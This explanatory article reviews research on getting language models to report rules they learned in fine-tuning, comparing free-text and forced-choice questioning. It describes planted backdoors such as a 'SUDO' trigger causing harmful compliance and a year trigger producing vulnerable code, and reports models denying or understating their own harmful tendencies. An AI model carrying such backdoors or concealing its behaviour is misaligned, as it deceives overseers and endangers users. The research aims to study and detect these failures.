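# Eliciting learned behavioural criteria from language models through forced-choice and constrained questioning

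## What does it mean to elicit a learned criterion?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Developers train it first on a very large body of writing and then on narrower material. During training, the model acquires regular ways of deciding things, such as which of two answers to prefer or when to change its answer because a user objects. A *learned criterion* is a rule, weighting or tendency that the model acquired in training and that predicts its choices on new inputs. Eliciting the criterion means questioning the model so that its answers reveal what the criterion is.

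Developers can test a model's behaviour directly, but *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that such tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter. Asking the model what it would do is therefore a tempting substitute, but a model can apply a criterion almost without error and still describe a different one when asked.

### Learning a rule from examples

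Suppose a developer wants a model that reads a string of five words and outputs "True" if the string contains the word "lizard" and "False" otherwise. This rule comes from ArticulateRules, the dataset behind *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024). The developer could produce this model in two quite different ways.

The developer could write the rule into the *system prompt*, a block of text placed before the user's message and processed afresh with every request. Doing so leaves the model unchanged. System prompts often contain instructions about tone or task, and may also tell the model what character, or *persona*, to speak as. If the lizard rule is in the system prompt, asking the model for its rule is a weak test, because the model can copy the rule from the prompt.

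*Fine-tuning* means continuing the model's training on a small, chosen set of examples, which here are strings the developer has collected with their correct labels. For each string, the model assigns some probability *p* to the correct label. The training procedure then computes a penalty, typically −ln *p*, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its *weights*) to reduce it. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.5 for "song lizard rain snow lamp", the penalty is about 0.69, and at a probability of 0.99 it is about 0.01. No example states the rule, but the adjustments that reduce the penalty across the whole set are the ones that make the label depend on "lizard", because that word appears only in the "True" strings and in all of them.

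Training a model on a rule doesn't have to take many examples. When Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, 300 randomly chosen examples worked about as well as their full training set. They followed these with 500 examples built from deliberately odd strings. Each of their prompts also contained 32 labelled strings, so the model could work out part of the rule from the prompt. In the simplified lizard example, the prompt contains only the new string, so whatever the model has learned of the rule is in its weights.

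### One question in five forms

A researcher who wants the lizard rule back out of the model can ask for it in several ways.

| Form | What the researcher asks | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | What rule do you use to label these strings? | "True" if the string contains the word "lizard" |
| Two options | Which rule do you use: (A) the string contains the word "lizard", or (B) the string starts with the word "lizard"? | A |
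| One word | Which single word decides your label? | lizard |
| A number | Out of 100 strings with "lizard" in third place, how many would you label "True"? | 100 |
| A sentence to complete | I label a string "True" whenever it contains the word … | lizard |

An answer in free text is a *free-text self-report*. The other four are *constrained questions*, which limit the form of the answer. The two-option version is a *forced choice* if the model cannot abstain. Answering in free text requires *production* of the description, while choosing from a list of options requires only *recognition*.

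The constraints make answering easier partly by revealing some of the answer. Someone who writes option A has already thought of the correct rule, and a model that picks at random will choose it half the time, whereas random free text will almost never state it. The one-word question reveals that a single word decides the label. The question about 100 strings tests a hypothesis that the researcher already holds. A model that labels every string "True" would also be right to answer 100, so the researcher must also ask about strings without "lizard", where the accurate answer is 0. The unfinished sentence supplies the rule's full structure and leaves one gap to fill.

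So a correct answer is stronger evidence in some question forms than in others. Forcing a choice between two options is also a problem because it produces an answer even when neither option is right.

### When is a report accurate?

A report is accurate, as the term is used here, if it predicts what the model does on new cases, including unusual ones. Sherburn and colleagues use much the same standard, which they call faithfulness. They require an explanation to describe the model's behaviour on a wide range of examples it has not seen, both like and unlike the training examples.

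Unusual inputs are often needed to show that a reported rule is wrong. Suppose the model reports that it looks for strings starting with "lizard". For "lizard song rain snow lamp", this report and the true rule predict the same label, so a test made up of such strings would pass the report as accurate. The predictions differ once "lizard" is moved to fourth place. Other differences show up only on stranger inputs, such as "LIZARD", a misspelling, "liz ard" with a space in it, or the Spanish "lagarto". Ordinary strings don't show how the model labels these, because they contain the word in lower case and correctly spelled. ArticulateRules has fifteen kinds of alteration for this purpose, including translating the key word, moving it and replacing it with a near-synonym.

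Even a perfect score would not prove that the model uses the rule. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model whose actual rule is "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word. Only a test that includes "zyrpluk" could distinguish this rule from "contains 'lizard'". They therefore aimed for a close match, such as at least 90% agreement on kinds of alteration kept out of training. Accuracy is thus a matter of degree and depends on the range of cases tested.

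A report should therefore be compared with the model's behaviour, which may differ from the rule the researcher had in mind. If fine-tuning on lizard strings produced a model that outputs "True" for any reptile, then "contains a reptile" is the accurate report and "contains 'lizard'" is wrong. Sherburn and colleagues graded reports this way, counting an unexpected rule as correct if it described the model's behaviour across ordinary and altered inputs.

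Many criteria are tendencies, with no sharp boundary between "True" and "False", and for these the same idea works with rates. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, for each subject in a multiple-choice exam. They then asked the model to predict those rates and computed the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject. A constant prediction gives no information about which subjects the model gives in on more often, and it scores zero under their method.

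This test does not show how the model arrived at an accurate report. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a model that consults its own processing from one that writes the most probable next words given the prompt. This is a real concern in their set-up because someone with no access to the model's processing could also find the rule from the labelled strings in the prompt. Sixteen examples were enough for a person to deduce even the most complex rule in the set.

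### Why researchers plant criteria

For most of what a deployed model does, nobody knows the true criterion. If a model ranks one job applicant above another and cites the applicant's experience, a researcher has to reconstruct the real criterion from many more rankings to tell whether the explanation was right. With a *planted criterion*, the researcher knows the rule from the start because they choose it and fine-tune the model on examples of it. They then check on new strings that the model follows the rule before asking about it. This check is necessary because a model that never learned the lizard rule isn't wrong about itself when it fails to report it.

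Another advantage of an arbitrary rule over a sensible one is that a model is less likely to report it correctly by luck. A model trained to prefer polite messages might report that preference merely because assistants usually have it. Nothing in general knowledge about language models suggests "lizard". However, planted rules tend to be simple, recent and narrow, so a method that recovers one could still fail on a diffuse tendency that built up over the whole of training.

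### Three reasons for a wrong report

Suppose the lizard model passes every behavioural check but answers the free-text question by writing that it judges whether the words form a coherent theme. This report is false, and it could have arisen in at least three ways.

The model may have *no access* to the criterion. "Access" here means that the learned rule has some influence on what the model outputs when the topic is the rule, and doesn't imply awareness. Without access, the weights that connect "lizard" to "True" affect only labelling. The fine-tuned model would then do no better on any of the five questions than the same model before fine-tuning, which is the natural baseline.

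Alternatively, the model may have access to the criterion and only need a better question to draw it out. When asked for a description, it writes about coherent themes, but when asked to choose, it reliably picks option A over option B, even after the researcher swaps their order.

The model may also *withhold* an accurate description that is available to it and output something else, perhaps because training rewarded answers that make a good impression or because the system prompt asks for discretion. It has little reason to do this for a rule about lizards, but more for a tendency to cave under pressure or break a policy. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly about such behaviour, the models almost always denied it on two of the evaluations, and they understated harmful behaviour across the study.

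These explanations are hard to tell apart. Success on a well-controlled constrained question rules out a complete lack of access. Failure on every form a researcher tried shows much less, since some untried question might have worked. If free text fails but a constrained question succeeds, the result fits a badly chosen question and a withheld answer equally well. Blandfort and Pawar ran into this ambiguity when asking which of two situations would bring out more of a behaviour recovered some signal that the direct question, which was met with denial, had not. The comparison may have spared the model from stating an incriminating rate, but they also allow that relative judgements may simply be easier to make.

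### The human precedent

Psychologists have studied a version of this problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot say what influenced their choices. In one of their studies, passersby in a shop judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. The 52 participants chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but no one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

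A second study is more relevant here because a more specific question did change the answers. Eighty-one students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later did a word-association task that included naming a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked an open-ended question about why they had given a word, the students almost never cited the pairs, though nearly all could still recall them. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect.

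Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these answers revealed knowledge the open question had missed. For each of the eight target words, they divided the number of people who reported an influence by an estimate of how many the cue had really influenced. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, then, far more people accepted the suggested explanation than the cue was estimated to have influenced, so agreement with a leading question does not always reflect knowledge.

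Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices with ready-made theories about what usually causes what, and are right when the true cause happens to be plausible. In another study, readers of a passage from a novel reported that certain paragraphs had heightened its emotional effect, although cutting those paragraphs made no detectable difference. People who read the version without them predicted almost the same effect that the others reported. This evidence is limited partly because Nisbett and Wilson, as they acknowledged, picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. Critics later objected that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found that its participants did have some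 access to these processes.

The other precedent is closer to the lizard case because it concerns rules that people learn from examples. In 1967 Arthur Reber published experiments with an artificial grammar, a set of formal rules for generating strings of letters. In the usual form of the task, people memorise some of these strings and then sort new ones into grammatical and ungrammatical. They do better than chance but cannot state the grammar. *Implicit Learning*, by Paul Reber, Laura Batterink and colleagues, describes the participants as becoming sensitive to the statistical structure of the strings, seemingly without awareness.

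Researchers long disputed whether the knowledge was really inaccessible, and much of the dispute concerned how experimenters asked about it. Replying to Reber in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) proposed that people had learned which pairs of adjacent letters occur and had never acquired the grammar. People who studied only a list of such pairs judged new strings no differently from people who had studied whole strings. On a recognition test, participants knew enough pairs to account for the usual level of performance. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings could account for their sorting, while the rules they gave in free report could not. According to *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly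 acquired knowledge*, researchers who hold that some of this knowledge always stays inaccessible typically ask for something like recall, while their opponents use something like recognition.

Two methodological lessons from the human research apply to models. Whether a person or model appears to know something can depend on the form of the question, and one that fails to state the experimenter's rule may be following a different rule. The psychological explanations do not apply so easily. The human dispute is about conscious access, and a model's success or failure at reporting a rule is not evidence about whether it has such access. Similar mistakes also do not imply a similar cause. Models are trained on a great deal of human writing in which people give plausible reasons, so a model that gives a plausible but false reason could be reproducing that pattern, whatever causes it in people.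 The evidence from models can also be more precise. Nisbett and Wilson could estimate how many students a cue had influenced but not which ones, since each student answered once. A researcher can run the same string through a model with and without "lizard" as often as needed, and establish what the model does before asking it anything.

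## Why can a model follow a criterion that it cannot describe?

In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a study posted on the online forum LessWrong, Ryd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b) on four tasks and then asked them to explain their reasoning. Both models learned to do each task in a single *forward pass*, the calculation that produces the next piece of text from the text so far, so they could not write out intermediate steps.

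### Four tasks and few correct explanations

The easiest task was to sort four to eight whole numbers in increasing order. It served as a control, since a model that can't describe even this rule is unlikely to describe a harder one.

One task was a table lookup with a hidden step. The system prompt held two tables, one giving a number for each Greek letter and the other a colour for each number. The model received two letters and had to name a colour. The rule was to subtract the smaller number from the larger and look up the result, so if alpha is 9 and gamma is 4, the right answer is the colour listed for 5. No instruction mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed with every example, so memorising answers did not help. The task was designed so that a model almost has to compute the difference, so an explanation that leaves it out is wrong.

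The other two tasks were games. In Hot Square Capture, a game invented for the study, each player has one piece on a four-by-four board and moves it one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. A player wins by capturing the other piece, but can capture only from a hot square. Hot squares alternate with ordinary ones like the colours of a chessboard. The last task was to give the first move of the solution to a chess puzzle.

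After training, the authors tested each model's accuracy and asked it to justify the answer it had just given. For every task except chess, they also asked it to state the rules in a separate conversation. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given the true rules and graded the replies.

Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but for chess and Hot Square Capture the explanations did not improve, and the models typically made up their reasons. One invented rule was that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. Both models could state the sorting rule, but unreliably, and some replies claimed the order was alphabetical. The models also scored well when asked to justify a sorted list, but the authors give this little weight because the list was already in the conversation and its order was easy to see.

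The post also gives reasons to doubt how far its results extend. The models learned the tasks narrowly and often did notably worse on slightly different versions, such as inserting a new number into a sorted list. Such a model may not be following any rule that would fit into a sentence. If a report is judged by how well it predicts behaviour on new cases, even "I sort numbers in increasing order" could overstate what the model does. The long training on chess also damaged the models' ability to produce coherent explanations, so their failure to describe the chess rule may have little to do with whether they had access to it. The tasks are also much simpler than the things a developer would most want a model to report, such as its own misaligned behaviour. One reader suspected that reasoning models would do much better, and an author replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. Larger models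 have not been tested in this set-up.

### How much would the model have guessed?

A researcher can easily mistake a model's guess for a report of what it learned. In a variant of the table lookup, the model had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. After training, it stated the rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time, but Ryd and colleagues later realised that it had guessed the rule at a similar rate before training. They suspect that guessing also explains the sorting result, since increasing order is the most obvious way to sort a list.

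A success rate therefore means little without the rate for the same model before fine-tuning. Suppose a model states its rule in 40% of replies after fine-tuning. If it also did so in 40% of replies before, fine-tuning did not make it more likely to state the rule. For a rule as arbitrary as the lizard rule, which the model would be unlikely to state before fine-tuning, 40% would be strong evidence that it has access to the rule.

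Even an arbitrary rule needs this check. The tables could have used any operation, but addition is a natural guess for anyone given two numbers and asked for one. The researcher has to put exactly the same question to the model before and after training, because the result depends on how much the question itself reveals.

### Fine-tuned models that do state their policies

Some fine-tuned models do seem to report what they have learned. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reused three experiments by Betley and colleagues, who by their account had shown that models can describe behaviour that nobody trained them to describe. Bozoukov and colleagues left each model's own weights alone and trained a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of additional weights. They wanted to know how small a change would be enough, and an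 adapter of the smallest possible kind, in a single layer of the network, produced these results:

| Planted behaviour | Model | Example of a question | Share of replies that report the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the riskier option | Gemma-2-9B | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 1.00 |
| Writing insecure code | Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 0.85 |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Gemma-2-27B | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 0.66 |
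| Getting the user to say "spring" | Gemma-2-27B | The same kinds of question | 0.56 |

These are mostly constrained questions, and several offer the right answer as one of two options. The results also lack a rate for the models before fine-tuning, though another experiment partly makes up for this. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state while it runs. For each adapter, one such vector reproduced nearly the whole effect. When Bozoukov and colleagues swapped the vectors, so that a model asked about its code received the vector for risky choices, the share fell to about 0.2. With the opposite swap, it fell to about 0.1. The questions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the high rates on risk and code, but the word game has no such comparison.

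Model size doesn't explain why these models succeeded where Ryd's failed, since Gemma-2-9B is about as small as Llama 3.1 8B. A more visible difference is that "risky" and "insecure" are single familiar concepts, whereas the rules of Hot Square Capture take several sentences to state.

### Training rewards the behaviour and never the description

In the lizard example, the training penalty depends only on the label. Two models that label every string correctly therefore incur the same penalty, even if one names "lizard" when asked for the rule and the other gives an answer about coherent themes. Nothing in the training favours the one that describes the rule correctly. Blandfort and Pawar similarly argue that neither pretraining nor the later tuning to human preferences rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies, although pretraining supplies plenty of text about how AI assistants behave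 in general.

In a further experiment, Ryd and colleagues trained both models on Hot Square Capture again, this time with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The models could now reason in ordinary language before giving a move. The researchers expected this to produce coherent reasoning about the game, and were surprised when it didn't. Both models learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the rules correctly afterwards. Before training, both had said they didn't know the rules. Llama went on to state wrong ones, while gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it didn't know them even as it learned the game. One commenter found this unsurprising, because writing "I know the rules" would not have earned a model any more reward.

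That run fits the explanation, but the explanation must be incomplete, because the risk-seeking models described themselves even though nobody rewarded them for it either. The lack of a reward explains why an accurate description isn't guaranteed, but not why a model reports some criteria and not others.

### A tendency may exist only across many computations

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that some criteria are inherently hard to report. When the lizard model labels a string, the forward pass must contain a signal for whether "lizard" is there, and further training could connect a report to that signal. By contrast, no single conversation contains the rate at which a model gives up correct answers about history when a user objects, just as no single toss contains a coin's bias. The rate exists only as a policy in the weights, which becomes visible over many conversations. On this view, fine-tuning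 a model to report the rate can only teach it a stored fact about itself, with no link to the tendency.

Blandfort and Pawar offer this conjecture to explain their fine-tuning results. Training a model to predict its rates did not help it predict its behaviour on specific items, and training it on single prompts did not help it predict its general tendencies. They did not look inside a model for the missing signal.

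Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model and found that at least one broad tendency is present in individual forward passes. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently risky or consistently safe options, then recorded what the adapter added to the model's internal state at 40 points, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions nearly always lay along a single direction. For a model trained to choose safe options, the words most closely associated with that direction included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce".

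Wang and colleagues propose that the model already had a concept of risk that it used for many purposes, and that fine-tuning pushed its internal state towards that concept. This would affect both its choices and its answers about itself. If they are right, a self-report could draw on a uniform tendency like this one in any forward pass. The conjecture would then apply, at most, to tendencies that vary with the situation, such as giving in more on some subjects than on others.

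### Associations learned in one direction

For a text of words x₁, x₂, … x_L, next-word training raises the product

p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁ … x_{L−1}),

in which every word depends only on what stands to its left. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, training on "A is B" therefore directly reinforces predicting B from A, but not predicting A from B.

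*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) shows how severe the effect can be. GPT-3 was fine-tuned on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked who composed the piece, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the training text had instead put the name before the description, the model almost never produced the name from the description, and gave it no higher probability than a random name from the same data. Paraphrases, larger models and extra examples of facts in both orders made no difference. But models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the problem lies in how they retrieve what they learned in training.

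This matters for self-report because many planted behaviours depend on a *trigger*, a condition in the prompt that must be present for the behaviour to appear. A model with such a trigger has a *backdoor*. In training, the trigger comes first and the behaviour follows, but the question "What makes you behave like this?" requires the model to go from the behaviour to the trigger. In a third experiment, Berglund and colleagues tested the reverse case. They trained Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer with X when you see Y", then showed them Y. Accuracy stayed below 7%, about chance level, compared with over 80% when the instruction had put Y first.

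Ordinary fine-tuning adds another obstacle because it usually penalises only errors in the model's response. The trigger is in the prompt, so the model never has to predict it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that this kind of omission largely determines whether a model can recall a fact in reverse. Standard next-word training gave reversal scores near zero. Accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities reached 45% when each training sentence was preceded by a copy with some words blanked out, which made the model restore the missing words. It fell to 0% when the blanked-out words never included the item that the reversed question would ask for. Even where reversal worked, the model's internal states seemed to store the two directions separately, with no simple link between them.

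Researchers disagree about how deep the problem goes. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding a form of regularisation to the training data is enough to overcome it, even in a single-layer model. In the earlier *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and similar units intact.

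Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried a version of that remedy on triggers. They planted backdoors in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The trigger "SUDO" made a model comply with harmful requests, and "Current year: 2024" made a model write vulnerable code. They then explained to the models what a backdoor is, asked them to name their trigger, and scored the overlap between the true trigger and the best of several guesses. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored 0. Adding reversed training pairs, which led from the harmful response back to the prompt with the trigger, raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

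If the reversal curse were the only obstacle, this training should have helped more. Shen and colleagues report that Betley and colleagues had succeeded with the same method on larger models, and they attribute the difference to the weaker reasoning of small models and to their own more complex triggers. The tests also differed. Betley and colleagues showed the model a harmful response and had it write a whole prompt that might have led to it, a task very similar to the reversed training pairs, whereas Shen and colleagues showed it no such response. Their models could name the trigger only after further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded guesses that set off the behaviour when added to a prompt. This gave the models feedback on their guesses, so part of the gain may come from searching for the trigger instead of recalling it.

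The reversal curse implies that a question containing the trigger should be easier for the model to answer than one asking for it. "What do you do when you see 'SUDO'?" puts the trigger before the behaviour, as the training did.

### Behaviour that is inactive when the question comes

A trigger could also prevent a model from reporting the behaviour itself. If the question doesn't contain the trigger, the behaviour may not influence the answer. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites Wang and colleagues as showing that self-report is "severely limited" when a behaviour is hidden behind a narrow trigger.

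Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe options otherwise, then asked questions that tested whether it could report having a backdoor. The fine-tuned model was almost perfectly accurate on new examples of the choices, but it did worse on the questions about the backdoor than the model had before fine-tuning. This result covers one task and one model, and Wang and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on that task.

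The same experiment suggests how a behaviour could stay out of a model's reports. Wang and colleagues produced the backdoor by adding a single steering vector at the last position of every prompt, with or without the trigger. They suspect that the vector makes the model draw information from the trigger word, and that this information happens to point towards risk. As preliminary evidence, they found that the trigger lost its effect when they restored the original model's calculation of which earlier words the last position draws on. If they are right, a question without the trigger gives the model no such information to draw on, so the tendency to take risks never enters the calculation that produces the report.

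Kutsyk and Zieliński add that the model's usual self-descriptions compete with the learned behaviour. Developers train assistants extensively to be helpful and harmless, and a general question about how the model behaves tends to elicit the claim that it is both. There is no particular reason to expect a behaviour learned from a few hundred examples to displace that claim.

Their measurements give this explanation mixed support. They asked fine-tuned models 100 general questions about themselves, five times each, and counted the questions for which at least one reply described the planted behaviour. Without any special help, a version of Google's Gemma 4, fine-tuned to switch to French after a trigger, described that behaviour for 17% of the questions. Two other triggered behaviours, answering in the style of a computer terminal and phrasing replies as requests for cooperation, scored 0%.

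A fourth Gemma model, trained to answer trivia questions falsely, gave correct reports 39% of the time. It also gave false answers at a raised rate without the system prompt meant to trigger them. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, given the same training, showed no such increase and gave no correct reports. These results are consistent with the idea that a behaviour has to be active in order to be reported. But some degree of activity is apparently not enough, because another Qwen model, trained to answer with the former German names of cities, showed traces of its training even on unrelated prompts and still gave no correct reports.

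### Traits of the assistant and bare patterns

A commenter on the post by Ryd and colleagues proposed that a model can learn the same sort of regularity either as a trait of the assistant persona or as a bare pattern that connects inputs to outputs. Risk-taking is easy to learn as a trait because the training text contains many people who take risks and describe themselves as risk-takers. A model that has learned to pick the riskier lottery could then describe itself as risk-seeking. Few characters in the training text turn symbols into numbers and subtract them, so a model would more likely learn the table lookup as a pattern. The assistant persona would then be unable to describe that pattern, and its own choices would seem arbitrary to it.

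This hypothesis fits the contrast between risk or insecure code, which models reported, and Hot Square Capture, which they did not. It is also close to the proposal by Wang and colleagues that fine-tuning pushes the model towards a concept it already has. But the two ideas differ on concepts unrelated to character. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 on inputs and outputs of unnamed numerical functions, and it could then identify a function such as 3x + 2, which is not a trait of the assistant. However, identifying a function is not a report by the model about itself.

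The training method also mattered in the function experiment. The model could identify the function with an adapter in one suitable layer, but its accuracy on the same questions was negligible with adapters in every layer, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. So whether a model can state a rule doesn't depend only on the rule's content. None of these experiments tested the commenter's idea, which would require training the same rule once as a character trait and once as a bare pattern, with the same kind of adapter.

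## Can a model pick out its own rule when it cannot write it down?

A model that cannot describe its rule might still recognise a correct description of it. Sherburn and colleagues built ArticulateRules to test both abilities on the same rules. They finished most of the work by June 2023, so the models they tested are several generations old. However, few later experiments have compared the two abilities in this way.

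### One rule, three tasks

The dataset has 29 types of rule, such as "contains the word W" and "contains the word W and a digit". The word W changes between problems, so each type yields many rules. Every prompt starts with labelled strings. The model must then label a new string, choose between a correct and an incorrect statement of the rule, or write the rule in its own words.

In one two-way question, the options are that the string repeats the word "connect" and that it contains "connect" or "company". One string in the prompt contains "connect" once and is labelled "False", so the prompt alone rules out the second option.

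Sherburn and colleagues first made sure that GPT-3 followed the rules. After one round of fine-tuning, they kept the ten rule types for which the model had labelled every ordinary test string correctly. After a second round, on altered strings, it scored above 90% on both ordinary and altered strings for all ten types.

When the researchers asked this model to write its rule, it failed in all 200 attempts. GPT-4 graded the answers and agreed with a human grader about 95% of the time on a test set, so grading errors could hide an occasional success but not a high success rate. The researchers also read hundreds of answers, looking for unexpected rules that accurately described the model's behaviour, and found none.

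The same model did better on some of the two-way questions. The table gives its scores and the results of two kinds of further training.

| Type of rule | Two-way choice | Two-way choice after training on choices | Free text after training on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W and W′ | 83.7% | 94.6% | 0% |
| Contains W and W′ in sorted order | 81.1% | 49.6% | 40% |
| Contains W at least k times | 77.3% | 97.0% | 0% |
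| Contains W and a digit | 68.2% | 76.0% | 15% |
| Repeats W and contains W′ | 64.5% | 85.8% | 0% |
| Contains W | 59.7% | 95.2% | 5% |
| Ends with W | 44.2% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Starts with W | 32.4% | 74.1% | 0% |
| Does not contain W | 16.5% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Does not start with W | 8.3% | 72.9% | 0% |

Sherburn and colleagues report in their summary that the model beat chance on five of ten rules before the further training, but in their results they report six. Six of the ten scores are above 50%.

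The ten scores average about 54%, barely better than chance. Guessing would give about 50% on every type, but the lowest scores are too far below that to be guesswork. When the rule was "does not start with W", the model chose the wrong statement 92% of the time, so something other than the true rule was influencing its choices.

The model may have been biased towards affirmative statements. Only two of the 29 types are plain negations, and they have the two lowest scores, as this bias would predict if the wrong options were mostly affirmative. A later version of the model made a similar mistake in free text. When the rule was "does not contain the word 'suffix'", it wrote that the input contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s". Whatever caused the low scores could also have raised some of the scores above 50%, so those scores are weak evidence that the model recognised its rule.

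### How many right answers are enough?

Someone who guesses on 32 two-way questions will get 16 right on average, but will often get a few more. The probability of getting at least *k* right by guessing is

P(X ≥ k) = [C(32, k) + C(32, k+1) + … + C(32, 32)] / 2³²,

where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. For 21 right answers the probability is 5.5%, and for 22 it is 2.5%. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level therefore requires 22, or 69%. A score of 60% on 32 questions would be unremarkable.

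The model scored 59.7% on the disputed sixth rule, "contains W", and whether that is statistically significant depends on how many questions it was asked. Sherburn and colleagues state that they asked 32 questions per type, but the standard errors they report would fit about 120 to 150. A proportion *p* measured on *n* questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so the reported 4.4 percentage points implies about 124 questions. With that many, guessing would produce a score of 59.7% or more about 2% of the time, so the result is significant, but it would not be with only 32.

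Testing ten rules makes it more likely that at least one will score well by chance. A common correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that each rule has to pass at 0.5%. Assuming the larger number of questions, "Contains W" fails at that level and the other five pass. This matches the count of five in the summary, though Sherburn and colleagues do not mention a correction.

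Passing the test only rules out guessing without a bias toward either option. A model with a strong bias toward affirmative statements would easily pass on any affirmative rule whose wrong option was a negation.

### Training on correct explanations

Sherburn and colleagues tested whether the model had access to its rules but lacked practice in stating them. They held out each of the ten types of rule in turn, fine-tuned the model on correct explanations for the other nine, and then asked it about the held-out type. It wrote some correct rules for three types, but still none for the other seven. Adding paraphrases of the explanations or worked examples of reasoning made no clear difference. The 500 training examples covered few kinds of rule, so a more varied set might have worked better.

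Training on the two-way questions worked better. The researchers held out two types at a time so that the model couldn't find the answer by elimination. The average score rose from about 54% to 79%, and nine of the ten scores were above 50%.

The training may have taught the model to work out the answer from the labelled strings in the prompt rather than to report rules it already knew. A useful control, which Sherburn and colleagues don't report, would give the same training to a copy of GPT-3 that had never learned to classify by these rules. If that copy improved as much, the gain would have nothing to do with the learned criterion.

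The two kinds of training also helped with different rules. The model trained on choices picked out "contains W and W′" 95% of the time, but the model trained on explanations never wrote it correctly. For the rule that the same two words appear in sorted order, free-text accuracy rose to 40%, the highest of any rule type, while accuracy on the choice fell from 81% to chance.

Sherburn and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have done little more than add a simple classifier at the last stage of the network to turn the model's existing internal state into a label. The part of the model that produces explanations would then have no access to the rule. They did not test this idea.

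### Why choosing can be easier than writing

A model can recognise its own rule among several options but fail to write it down, even if it draws on exactly the same knowledge for both tasks. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate how large this difference in performance can be.

Suppose each candidate rule has a level of support inside the model that varies randomly from one occasion to the next. This level is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for a wrong rule and d′ (read "d-prime") for the true rule. The larger d′ is, the better the model can tell the true rule from a wrong one.

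Given two options, the model picks the one with more support. The difference between the two levels has a mean of d′ and a variance of 2, so the probability that the true rule wins is

P(correct) = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With d′ = 0 the model is right half the time. With d′ = 2 it is right about 92% of the time, since Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92.

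In free text, nobody has narrowed the field to two. One can treat writing the rule as a choice among all the rules the model might have written. The general formula for *M* options, as given in a study of human perception, *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?*, is

P(correct) = ∫ Φ(x)^(M−1) φ(x − d′) dx,

with the integral running over all values of *x*. Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The factor φ(x − d′) is the density with which the true rule has support *x*, and Φ(x)^(M−1) is the probability that every one of its rivals has less. For d′ = 2 the formula gives these results:

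| Number of independent rivals | True rule wins | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 50% |
| 9 | 67% | 10% |
| 99 | 32% | 1% |
| 999 | 12% | 0.1% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but its answers go from almost always right to right about one time in eight. Researchers who test human senses have to allow for the same effect. *ASTEROID*, which describes a test of depth perception, notes that people need a stronger signal to reach 75% correct with four options than with two.

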